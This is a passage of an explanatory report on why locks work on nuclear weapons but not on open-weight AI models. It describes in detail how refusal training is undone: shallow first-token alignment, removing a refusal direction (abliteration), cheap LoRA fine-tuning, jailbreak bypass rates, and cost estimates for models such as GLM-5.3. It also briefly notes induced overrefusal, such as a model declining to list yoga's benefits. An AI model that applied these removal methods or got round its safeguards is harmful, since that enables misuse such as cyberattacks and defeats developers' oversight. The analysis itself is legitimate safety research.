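They are evidence that an organisation can make a lock useless without altering its mechanism. An inspector who tested the Minuteman lock would have found that it worked. In that respect it resembled nominal approval. Wiesner's memo had described a legitimate way to do something similar. In an emergency, a superior could release the combination to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would then be as ready to use as it was before the lock was fitted.

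Strategic Air Command seems to have started using real codes in 1977 when they helped it save on staff, though sources give different reasons for the change. Blair had just co-written an article warning that terrorists might seize a launch centre, and Bellovin says it prompted a swift official reaction. The command's own history gives staffing as the reason. According to Nuclear Companion, the command was cutting its Minuteman crews by a third and wanted to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. With only one officer awake, the rule that two people must watch each other offered little protection, so the command needed a technical control. The National Park Service records that crews at one base moved to single 24-hour shifts in July 1977, which fits this account.

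### Discipline instead of codes

For decades the US Navy did not put PALs on most of its weapons. According to the Columbia page, this was because the weapons were unlikely to be captured at sea, no foreign troops had custody of them, and radio contact with submarines was difficult. Firing a submarine's missiles instead required several keys, announcements over the loudspeakers and the cooperation of most of the crew, so a captain who wanted to start a war would have had to persuade or deceive dozens of people. The Navy later added a coded control to its submarines.

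Britain relied on discipline for longer. The BBC reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force had armed its nuclear bombs with a simple key, and no code, until it retired the last of them in 1998. The government's chief scientific adviser had recommended PALs in the 1960s, but the Royal Navy objected that it would be wrong to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders.

A serious argument for the British approach is that a code held by someone else may not arrive, especially if an enemy has just destroyed the headquarters that would send it. A country with a few submarines and a small territory has more reason to fear this than the United States does. Relying on discipline also doesn't make the weapon less reliable.

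But discipline protects a weapon only while disciplined people hold it. When French generals rebelled in Algeria, the French government set off a nuclear device there so that the rebels could not seize it. If the Soviet army had captured a British bomb, no code would have stopped it from using the weapon, whereas an American bomb with a working PAL would have stayed locked.

### Four conditions for a lock that holds

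A lock like the PAL works against the weapon's holder under four conditions: the holder does not have the secret that opens it, the lock is tied into something the weapon needs to work, tampering destroys the weapon's value, and there are few enough weapons to keep track of. A gun turret could partly meet some of these conditions, but a downloaded AI model meets almost none.

Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes for Minuteman, according to Air Force Global Strike Command, so the crews depend on outsiders. The Super aEgis II also has a password, but the operator enters it. Headquarters could not send a code for every shot at a missile arriving in a few seconds. It could send a code that unlocks the automatic mode for an hour, which would stop a gun crew from switching to that mode on its own. This would not restrain the army, which would hold both the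 gun and the code.

The seller of an exported turret could keep the code, much as the United States did with its allies, but few buyers would want their defences to depend on reaching a foreign company. Pakistan similarly feared that American lock technology for its nuclear weapons might contain a hidden "kill switch".

A developer cannot keep any part of an open model secret from its holder. The developer could encrypt the file, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer can then copy and change them. Special hardware could keep the weights hidden from the computer's owner, but a model released only in that form would no longer have open weights.

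The second requirement, a lock tied into the weapon's function, is easier to meet with a bomb than with a gun. Removing a PAL means taking apart a very complicated device in which small errors matter. A machine gun's firing mechanism is simple, and armies have mechanics and spare parts. A maker could instead build the lock into the aiming software, so that an army that removed it could no longer hit a drone. That would raise L considerably, at least until the army wrote or bought other software.

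Although a model's refusals are in the same weights as everything else it has learned, its ability to answer some questions doesn't depend on refusing others. A holder can therefore remove the refusals and keep most of the rest.

A turret could be built to disable itself when someone tampers with it, but buyers would be hard to persuade. A clumsy repair or a nearby explosion might trigger the mechanism and leave an air base undefended during an attack. Governments accept the same risk with nuclear weapons because they hardly ever expect to use them and because one unauthorised use could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

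Someone who holds a model file can copy it before tampering with it. If tampering ruins the model 99 times out of 100 and the holder makes 500 independent attempts, each on a fresh copy, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. A real holder would also learn from the failures. At the same failure rate, a thief with one stolen bomb has a single attempt and a 1 per cent chance. Researchers who train open models to break when someone tampers with them have to account for the holder's ability to make copies.

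A force of a few hundred missiles is also small enough for the Air Force to manage the codes and inspect the crews closely. Changing the Minuteman codes meant sending teams to the launch sites, a process that could take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* (2024) reports that in 2024 the Air Force changed the codes remotely across the whole missile force for the first time. After one inspection of the crews, the Air Force took 17 officers off Minuteman duty.

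An army knows where its turrets are and could inspect them too, but the inspectors would work for the same army that chose their mode. Strategic Air Command's many inspections didn't prevent its locks from being set to zero, and its own crews checked that they stayed that way.

Nobody has a list of the computers that hold a copy of a popular open model such as gpt-oss-120b. Even if an inspector found and deleted a copy whose refusal training had been removed, the holder could download another one the same day.

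## Why does a little training undo a model's refusals?

Refusals are easy to remove because the training that adds them uses far less data than pre-training and changes only a small part of what a model does. In 2024 one group of researchers traced refusal mainly to the first few words of a reply, and another to a single pattern of activity inside the model. Later work has complicated both accounts, especially for very large models and models that reason before they answer.

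### The first few words

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the request and everything written so far. A reply that begins "I cannot" will therefore probably continue as a refusal, as it would in most human writing.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much a refusal depends on its first few words. They gave models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta with refusal training, began 96.1 per cent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without refusal training gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. For Google's Gemma-7B, also without refusal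 training, it fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Pre-training alone had taught these models how a sentence with that opening usually continues.

A developer can make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers, and refusal training seems to do mostly that. Qi and colleagues took versions of a model with and without refusal training, ran both on the same harmful answers, and compared the probabilities they gave to each token. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, a pattern Qi and colleagues call *shallow safety alignment*.

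The way developers train refusals may explain why a little training undoes them. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start to help and then stop halfway. Developers also score the model's own replies, but a model that always opens by declining rarely produces a harmful continuation, so the scoring rarely penalizes one.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening multiplied by the probability that the model continues from it. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.9 before refusal training, which gives 0.63. If the training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0009. The model then does very well in tests, but it is still 90 per cent likely to continue a harmful answer once it has started one. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in Llama-2-7B-Chat. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful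 answer, the model went on to give harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time.

This also helps explain why fine-tuning works so fast. Training changes a model most where its predictions are most wrong. The usual measure of error for a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token in the training example. The opening token of a harmful answer, with a probability of 0.001, has an error of 6.9, while a later token with a probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.1. Training on harmful answers therefore changes the model's predictions most at the opening, which is also where refusal training changed them most. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two updates to the weights, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six.

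The best evidence that the opening of an answer matters comes from a variant of this experiment. Qi and colleagues restricted how far training could shift the probabilities of the first few tokens, and the share of harmful answers ended at 4.6 per cent instead of 88.9 per cent. A holder who wants to remove the refusals would leave out the restriction.

Shallowness doesn't explain everything. The same researchers trained a version of Llama-2 to return to a refusal even after a harmful start. When its reply began with five supplied harmful tokens, it gave harmful content only 2.8 per cent of the time, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its refusals. Deeper refusals seem to help more against bypass than against removal. Models can also be trained to refuse more deeply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a different training order made models suppress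 unsafe tokens about three times as strongly over the whole reply.

### One direction inside the model

A model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which each layer updates. Such a list can be treated as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and its average on harmless ones. This difference is also an arrow, and they found that its direction controls refusal. They found such a *refusal direction* in each of 13 open models, which had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (roughly, weights).

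Removing the refusal direction led models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests to answer many of them. When it was added, models refused even harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

To remove a direction, one subtracts from the activations whatever part of them lies along it. Mathematicians call this a projection:

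**x′ = x − (x · r)r**

Here **x** is the list of activations and **r** is the refusal direction, scaled to a length of 1. Multiplying the matching entries of **x** and **r** and adding the results gives the product **x · r**, which measures how far **x** extends along **r**.

Suppose a model has only two dimensions, **r** is (0.6, 0.8), and a harmful request produces the activations (5, 5). Then **x · r** is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5, or 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6). A harmless request on the same subject might produce (1.4, 0.2), for which **x · r** is only 1. Subtracting (0.6, 0.8) from it also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The rest of the model now receives the same values for both requests, so it processes them the same way. In a real model, thousands of other dimensions keep their values, and the activations still carry information about the request's subject.

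Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights so that no layer's output has a component along **r** has the same effect as subtracting that component each time the model runs. This permanent edit is the original form of abliteration. Unlike fine-tuning to remove refusals, it needs no examples of harmful answers.

The refusal direction and the shallow opening may reflect the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction in the activations between the end of the request and the first words of the reply. They allow that it could represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, cites later work by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing. A model that answers a dangerous request under a jailbreak may still have classed the request internally as harmful.

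### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They searched for such directions with an optimisation method, instead of comparing averages, and found cones of them. A cone contains every arrow that can be made by adding non-negative amounts of a few basic arrows. If the basic arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which contains infinitely many directions.

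Many refusal directions could still be versions of one mechanism. Even two directions at right angles can depend on each other, because later layers mix the activations and removing one direction may change the effect of the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that stay unaffected when the others are removed, and found several.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain why removing one direction had worked so well even though refusal has more than one. It compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and of tasks the model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, but adding any of them changed how often the model refused by about the same amount. The kinds apparently share a core and differ mainly in style.

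That core is harder to isolate in some models than in others. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing the most promising direction from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B turned only 4 per cent of refusals into coherent answers. Removing another got rid of 88 per cent, but only because the model began to write nonsense. This is a failure of one technique, and fine-tuning doesn't depend on finding a single direction.

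### Models that reason first

GPT-OSS-20B is a *reasoning model*, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so the decision to refuse can form in the written reasoning as well as in the activations. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models. In those that had learned to reason by imitating a larger model, small differences in the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. This resembles shallow refusal, except that the crucial words come in the reasoning instead of the reply. Removing a refusal direction worked less reliably than in ordinary models and damaged other abilities more.

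Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two influences in the 8-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B. They reversed only 39 per cent of refusals when they steered the model's activations away from refusal but kept its original reasoning, 70 per cent when they deleted the reasoning, and 94 per cent when they let the model write new reasoning under the same steering. The written reasoning therefore protects the refusal only if it is left unchanged.

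Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed the refusal direction from the same model's weights, and its refusal rate fell only from 45.4 to 26.2 per cent. That is a much weaker result than the 94 per cent figure, which seemed the relevant comparison because a model with edited weights also writes new reasoning. Steering can push activations harder than a projection does, which may account for some of the gap.

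### A trillion parameters

Arditi and colleagues warned that their finding might not hold for larger models. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied one standard form of abliteration to 24 open models, the largest being Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters. They work for Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking tests but still refuse other harmful requests.

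On the company's own test, K2's refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 100 to 7 per cent. It still refused every request for explicit content and 88 per cent of requests for misinformation, but only 44 per cent of requests that would violate someone's privacy. On public benchmarks, refusals of cybercrime requests fell much less, from 88 to 51 per cent. The edited models complied most often with requests like those the researchers had used to find the direction.

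Editing a few middle layers had been enough in some earlier models, but it failed in the largest ones because many of their layers contribute to refusal. Yet a model's size did not predict how much its refusals would fall. The same procedure lowered refusals by 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, 1.4 points in the larger Qwen3-14B, 22.8 points in K2, and not at all in Mistral-Large, which has 123 billion parameters.

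Hadetskyi and colleagues think that the method of safety training best predicts how easily a little further training undoes a model's refusals. Their evidence is thin, because every model trained with one of the apparently resistant methods belongs to the Qwen3 family, and so does the very susceptible Qwen3-8B. They also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can miss refusals that are worded unusually.

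A model that resists this procedure can still lose its refusals. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that other tools can strip Mistral-Large of its refusals, although it then loses them on every subject. Newer and larger models therefore don't reliably keep their refusals, but removing them for the first time may take more skill or computing, which raises C, the cost of removal.

### Losing refusals by accident

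*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, though less than training on harmful data does. The size of the effect varies greatly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent. Training it on school mathematics instead raised the share to only 3.3 per cent, and a version of Gemma hardly changed with either task.

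Part of the cause is the new training material. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained a small Llama model on harmless questions with human-written answers, then repeated the training with the same questions and answers the model had written itself. Its refusals weakened far less the second time, so the damage came mainly from the unfamiliar content or style of the human-written answers, not from the training process.

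It is harder to explain why training on harmless material weakens refusals at all. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) points out that refusals often weaken within a few updates, and by an amount that depends on the task. Random changes to a model's billions of weights would not produce this pattern, and would be unlikely to disturb the relatively few weights that matter most for safety. One explanation, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes as "elasticity", is that pre-training uses so much more data than safety training that a model springs back towards its earlier behaviour with further training.

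A third possibility is that some harmless examples happen to push the weights in the opposite direction to safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers fine-tuned models on the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with safety training. The models still complied with more than 52 per cent of harmful requests. Randomly chosen examples did more damage, so conflict makes the loss worse, but general drift is enough to cause it. Drift may also move the refusal directions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that they both moved and weakened when researchers trained a Llama model on ten harmful examples.

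Some of the reported losses may be measurement errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four models until they did well at a useful task, as a real developer would. On tasks with checkable answers, harmful replies generally became more common early in training and then rarer again. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started, and only the smallest model got worse on average. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

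Losing refusals by accident is still a risk, especially for a company that trains a model briefly and doesn't test it again. A firm that teaches a model to summarise customers' calls may weaken the model's refusals and have no reason to look for the change. The turret has no close equivalent, because recalibrating its aim does not normally weaken the approval step.

### What else changes when refusals go

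Side effects count towards L, the lost function. Abliteration usually does little harm to a model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In the largest model of each family that Arditi and colleagues tested, scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points. Among the 24 models that Hadetskyi and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3 lost the most on MMLU, at 2.8 points, and no other model lost more than 0.6.

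TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, is the main exception. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in Arditi and colleagues' largest models, and by 3.0 to 8.3 points when Wollschläger and colleagues applied the same method to seven other models. The test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which resemble subjects that models refuse to discuss. Choosing the direction more carefully reduced the loss by 40 per cent on average, so better knowledge of how refusal works lets a holder remove it with fewer side effects.

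Fine-tuning can damage a model more than removing its refusal direction does. Halloran used both methods to remove refusals from six models and found that fine-tuning lowered their scores on general tasks by an average of 13.4 per cent, against 2.2 per cent for direction removal. Fine-tuning also made the models much less accurate. It raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries that contradicted or misstated their source from 54.7 to 96.7 per cent, while direction removal lowered it to 43.3 per cent. But Halloran used only one fine-tuning recipe, and a better one might do less harm. Direction removal also harmed reasoning models, two of which lost more than 5 per cent on the general tasks.

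Ordinary tests can miss changes in how a model makes decisions. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared a model from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with abliterated copies, which had been edited to remove refusals. All four predicted whether each of 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in each of 18 separate weeks, answering every question five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused this task, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

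The abliterated copies nevertheless predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also used fewer words that express uncertainty when they criticised their own decisions (2.73 instead of 3.68 per 100 words for Gemma, and 1.29 instead of 3.46 for Qwen). Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by a trivial 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen. None of the models, edited or not, showed any skill at picking shares.

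Fafuła registered the prediction about optimism in advance, which makes that result more convincing than the one about uncertain words, for which the word list was compiled after the experiment. But the same person made both abliterated copies, so the shift could come from that person's version of the procedure. It might also be smaller or absent in other kinds of work. A little extra optimism about Polish shares would not matter to someone who wants instructions that the original model would refuse to give, but it could matter to a firm that relies on an abliterated model to judge risks, and the firm would not learn of it from an MMLU score.

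## What does it cost to strip refusals from an open model?

The researchers who have reported the cost of stripping refusals from a large open model spent between about $200 and $4,400, mostly on renting computers. Costs have stayed in that range even though the newest models tested are more than ten times the size of the first. These figures exclude wages, and only the first person to strip a model has to pay them, because others can use the same stripped copy.

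### Llama 2 for under $200

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reported in 2023 that ten harmful examples and less than 20 cents were enough to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is one of the lowest prices, but it is for a hosted model. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, so OpenAI kept control of the altered model.

Stripping refusals from an open model takes hardware that the holder owns or rents. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the most capable open model when it came out. The money went on preparing training examples and renting a single GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a comparatively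 small set of extra numbers that adjust their effect. This takes much less memory than retraining the whole model, so one GPU was enough.

The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95 per cent, and the stripped model refused five, or 0.6 per cent. Fine-tuning also weakened refusals on copyright, a subject that the training examples did not cover. When Lermen and colleagues tried 103 requests about copyright, the stripped model refused only about 12.

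These counts are fairly reliable. A person read all 886 answers, a program searched them for typical refusal phrases, and the researchers reported the higher count. But a low refusal rate doesn't show that the answers would help a criminal much.

Stripping out refusals also worked better than jailbreaking. On another set of 520 harmful requests, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35 to 55 per cent of the time under a simple jailbreak. The stripped 70B model refused five of the 520 requests without the jailbreak and none with it.

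Stripping refusals from a smaller model costs even less. When Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned the refusals out of Llama 3 8B, the training took about ten minutes on one GPU, or about 33 cents at a plausible rental price of $2 an hour. That figure doesn't include the work of writing good examples of harmful requests and answers, which they point out takes real effort.

### Kimi K2.5 for under $500

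Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 14 times as many as Llama 2 70B. In April 2026, independent evaluators reduced its refusal rate from 100 to 5 per cent in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing.

Cheap edits to the weights worked less well on K2.5 than fine-tuning did. Similarly, its predecessor, Kimi K2, still refused many cybercrime requests in public tests after Hadetskyi and colleagues had abliterated it. A holder of either model who tries the easiest method may therefore have to learn a harder one. That raises C, the cost of removal, but not by much, because fine-tuning is available for under $500.

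Skilled labour may well cost more than the computing. If a specialist worked for all ten hours and charged $100 an hour, the labour would cost $1,000, at least twice the computing bill. Someone without the skill would need longer or would have to hire a specialist.

### GLM-5.3 for about $4,400

In August 2026 Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3, which can write working *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Anthropic, the American company that makes the closed Claude models, tested how well GLM-5.3's refusals held up. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests.

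The 100 per cent figure came from abliteration. In *Open weights, no brakes*, the blogger Vonk (2026) cites an Anthropic analysis that put the cost of abliterating GLM-5.3 at about 2,200 GPU hours, or roughly $4,400. Anthropic estimated that a team experienced in such work would need only about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200. The edit reduced the model's refusal rate for clearly harmful requests from more than 90 per cent to between 2 and 12 per cent.

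Both estimates come to exactly $2 per GPU hour (4,400 ÷ 2,200 and 1,200 ÷ 600), so they probably cover only GPU rental, not the researchers' time. At $3 an hour, the first attempt would have cost $6,600 and the practised team's $1,800.

The two estimates differ by 1,600 GPU hours, or 73 per cent of the total, so on Anthropic's figures most of the computing in a first attempt goes on finding out what works. A team can skip that work if it has done the job before or learns from someone who has. This part of C therefore tends to fall over time, even if the model's refusals stay as strong as they were at release.

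The table compares the three large models. Its fifth column divides the cost by the number of parameters.

| Model and date of test | Parameters | Method | Computing cost | Cost per billion parameters | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, 2023 | 70 billion | Fine-tuning | Under $200 | Under $2.90 | 95% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, April 2026 | About 1 trillion | Fine-tuning | Under $500 | Under about $0.50 | 100% | 5% |
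| GLM-5.3, September 2026 | 753 billion | Abliteration | About $4,400 ($1,200 with practice) | $5.84 ($1.59 with practice) | Over 90% | 2–12% |

Larger models don't necessarily cost more to strip of refusals. Kimi K2.5 is the largest of the three and cost the least per parameter, while GLM-5.3 is smaller and cost about nine times as much in total. This may be partly because Anthropic's figure includes trial and error that other teams left out. The teams also used different test requests, so the refusal rates are only roughly comparable between rows. The rise from $200 to $4,400 doesn't mean that developers have made refusals 22 times harder to remove.

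### How much ability survives

Even an inexpensive removal is not worthwhile if it ruins the model, because the damage counts towards L, the lost function. Lermen and colleagues found no damage on two general tests. The stripped model's score rose from 62 to 63 per cent on MMLU, a broad academic exam, and from 82 to 83 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 did no worse on science questions after Anthropic's edit.

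These results are better for the holder than Halloran's, in which fine-tuning clearly lowered scores on general tasks. A careful team can apparently avoid most of that loss. But general exams and science questions don't cover everything a holder might want from a model, and the Polish share experiment found changes in judgement that an exam would not detect.

Multiplying compliance by accuracy, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, gives a rough measure of how much dangerous help a model provides. If accuracy stays the same, this measure rises in proportion to compliance. Llama 2's compliance with harmful requests rose from 5 to 99.4 per cent, so dangerous help increased about twentyfold for less than $200. GLM-5.3's compliance rose from under 10 per cent to at least 88 per cent, or roughly ninefold. The increase is smaller because the original complied somewhat more often and the stripped copy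 still sometimes refuses.

### The cost of running the model

GLM-5.3 has 753.3 billion parameters, according to noze's company blog post *GLM-5.3*, which makes it far too big for a laptop. US government testers used a compressed format for the previous version, GLM-5.2, that takes up one byte per parameter. In that format, GLM-5.3's weights alone would fill about 753 gigabytes. The same testers used H200s, data-centre GPUs with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Six H200s could just hold the weights, and a server with eight would leave some memory for running the model.

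At $2 per GPU hour, a server with eight GPUs costs $384 a day, or about $140,000 for a year of continuous use. The $4,400 that Anthropic spent on abliteration would pay for about eleven and a half days on this server, and a practised team's $1,200 would pay for about three. For someone who intends to run the model all year, removing its refusals adds about 1 to 3 per cent to the computing bill.

The need for data-centre hardware therefore keeps many people from using GLM-5.3 at all, but it does little to protect the refusals, because stripping them adds little to the cost for anyone who can afford the server. Vonk, who usually argues in favour of running models at home, writes that the barrier has dropped from getting into an access programme for vetted defenders to paying a rental bill.

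Someone who needs the model only briefly faces a different sum. In one of Anthropic's sessions, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working chain of exploits. It took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Spending $4,400 on abliteration would make little sense for a single job like that. It would add only $4.40 per job for a group that ran 1,000 of them, or $4.40 per person if 1,000 people shared the stripped copy. (Flash has 321 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the full model, and would probably cost less to strip.)

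Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. According to noze, the licence expressly allows users to fine-tune the model and to make and distribute modified versions. Its one added condition concerns businesses that sell access to the model.

### When a free bypass is enough

A holder can often bypass a model's refusals without changing its weights, and so without using 2,200 GPU hours. Anthropic tried two ways of doing this with GLM-5.3, 50 times each. One worked in 64 per cent of attempts and the other in 92 per cent.

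For someone who wants one request answered, the weaker bypass is nearly as good as removing refusals. If each attempt has an independent 64 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.36³, or 95 per cent.

Long jobs are different because the model may refuse at any stage. Suppose an attack on a company's network has ten stages, and the model has a 0.64 probability of complying at each one and otherwise abandons the job. The chance of finishing is 0.64¹⁰, or about 1 per cent. The better bypass raises the probability of complying at each stage to 0.92, and the chance of finishing to 0.92¹⁰, or 43 per cent. The calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since a model that has accepted a false premise at the first stage will often keep accepting it, and a person can restart a failed stage. But it indicates why groups that want models to work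 for hours without supervision would pay for abliteration.

The abliterated copy complied in all 50 of its attempts, but this is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 6 per cent. On clearly harmful requests, Anthropic found refusal rates between 2 and 12 per cent. The stripped copy still refuses some requests, so a refusal could still interrupt an unsupervised job.

### Tasks that the models never refused

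The cost of removing refusals matters only for tasks that a model refuses in the first place. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found a large gap in what GLM-5.2 refuses (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The model, which Z.ai released in June 2026, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks where testers had it develop exploits step by step without stating a malicious purpose.

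The result for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released a month later, was similar. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. With its refusal training in place, it completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts. An attacker would therefore not need to spend anything on removing refusals for this kind of work.

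A developer cannot easily close this gap with refusal training, because the same exploit can serve a criminal or a security team that wants to prove a flaw is real. A model that refused all such work would be useless to the security team, but if it refuses only requests that state a malicious purpose, holders can leave the purpose out.

On biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. The comparison with the American models reflects more than refusal training, because CAISI tested them as the public gets them, in some cases with classifiers that the supplier runs. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with refusal training as the model's only safeguard. Z.ai's hosted version might have answered fewer of the questions. The comparison is still realistic for someone deciding which model to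 misuse, because a downloaded copy comes without the supplier's filters.

GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks fairly well in both subjects, and many of them made its answers less detailed. CAISI warns that its tests give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since holders can also remove the refusals and CAISI did not test a copy without them. A developer can make a model more resistant to prompts, and do better in such tests, without raising the cost of abliteration.

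A holder would want to keep one of the safeguards CAISI tested, which is resistance to *agent hijacking*. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email or a document so that an AI agent that reads them starts working for the attacker. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. If abliteration weakened this resistance, a stripped agent could be easier to turn against its own user, and L would be higher than an estimate based on exam scores. The published tests of stripped models that give a price do not measure resistance to hijacking.

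### Whose numbers to trust

Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that open models are dangerous. It doesn't publish its own weights, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and, as Vonk points out, Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a news report, contrasts the views of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with those of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells the GPUs that people need to run these models.

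Anthropic's estimate of the removal cost is the highest of the three, whereas one would expect a low figure if the company's interest had distorted it. The Kimi K2.5 evaluators spent less than an eighth as much to strip a larger model. The general finding that removal is cheap therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic, although the exact GLM-5.3 figures do.

Anthropic's comparison with its own models deserves more caution. Fasano and colleagues write that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But Anthropic could try only one of the three methods on Claude as a customer would, because its service does not allow the second, and the third, abliteration, requires the weights. The result reflects who holds the weights more than how well each company trains its models to refuse.

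Fasano and colleagues also describe GLM-5.3 as released without meaningful safeguards, but according to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The company held back the weights for two weeks after the launch to finish testing and strengthening these protections. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote a risk guide with Z.ai, said this was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

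Of the protections Z.ai listed, only the training comes with the downloaded weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it cannot control how people modify the weights after release. The two companies therefore disagree less about the facts than about what counts as "meaningful". Training a model to refuse over 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests guards against careless or casual misuse, but offers very little protection against someone with $4,400 to spend on removing the refusals. The same is true of any open model that relies on refusal training alone.

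CAISI's separate assessment of GLM-5.3 bears on B, the benefit of removing the refusals. Anthropic found the model almost level with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at hacking. GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model yet for such work but put it about four months behind the best American models. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1 per cent on the same set of flaws, and the best American model scored 100.

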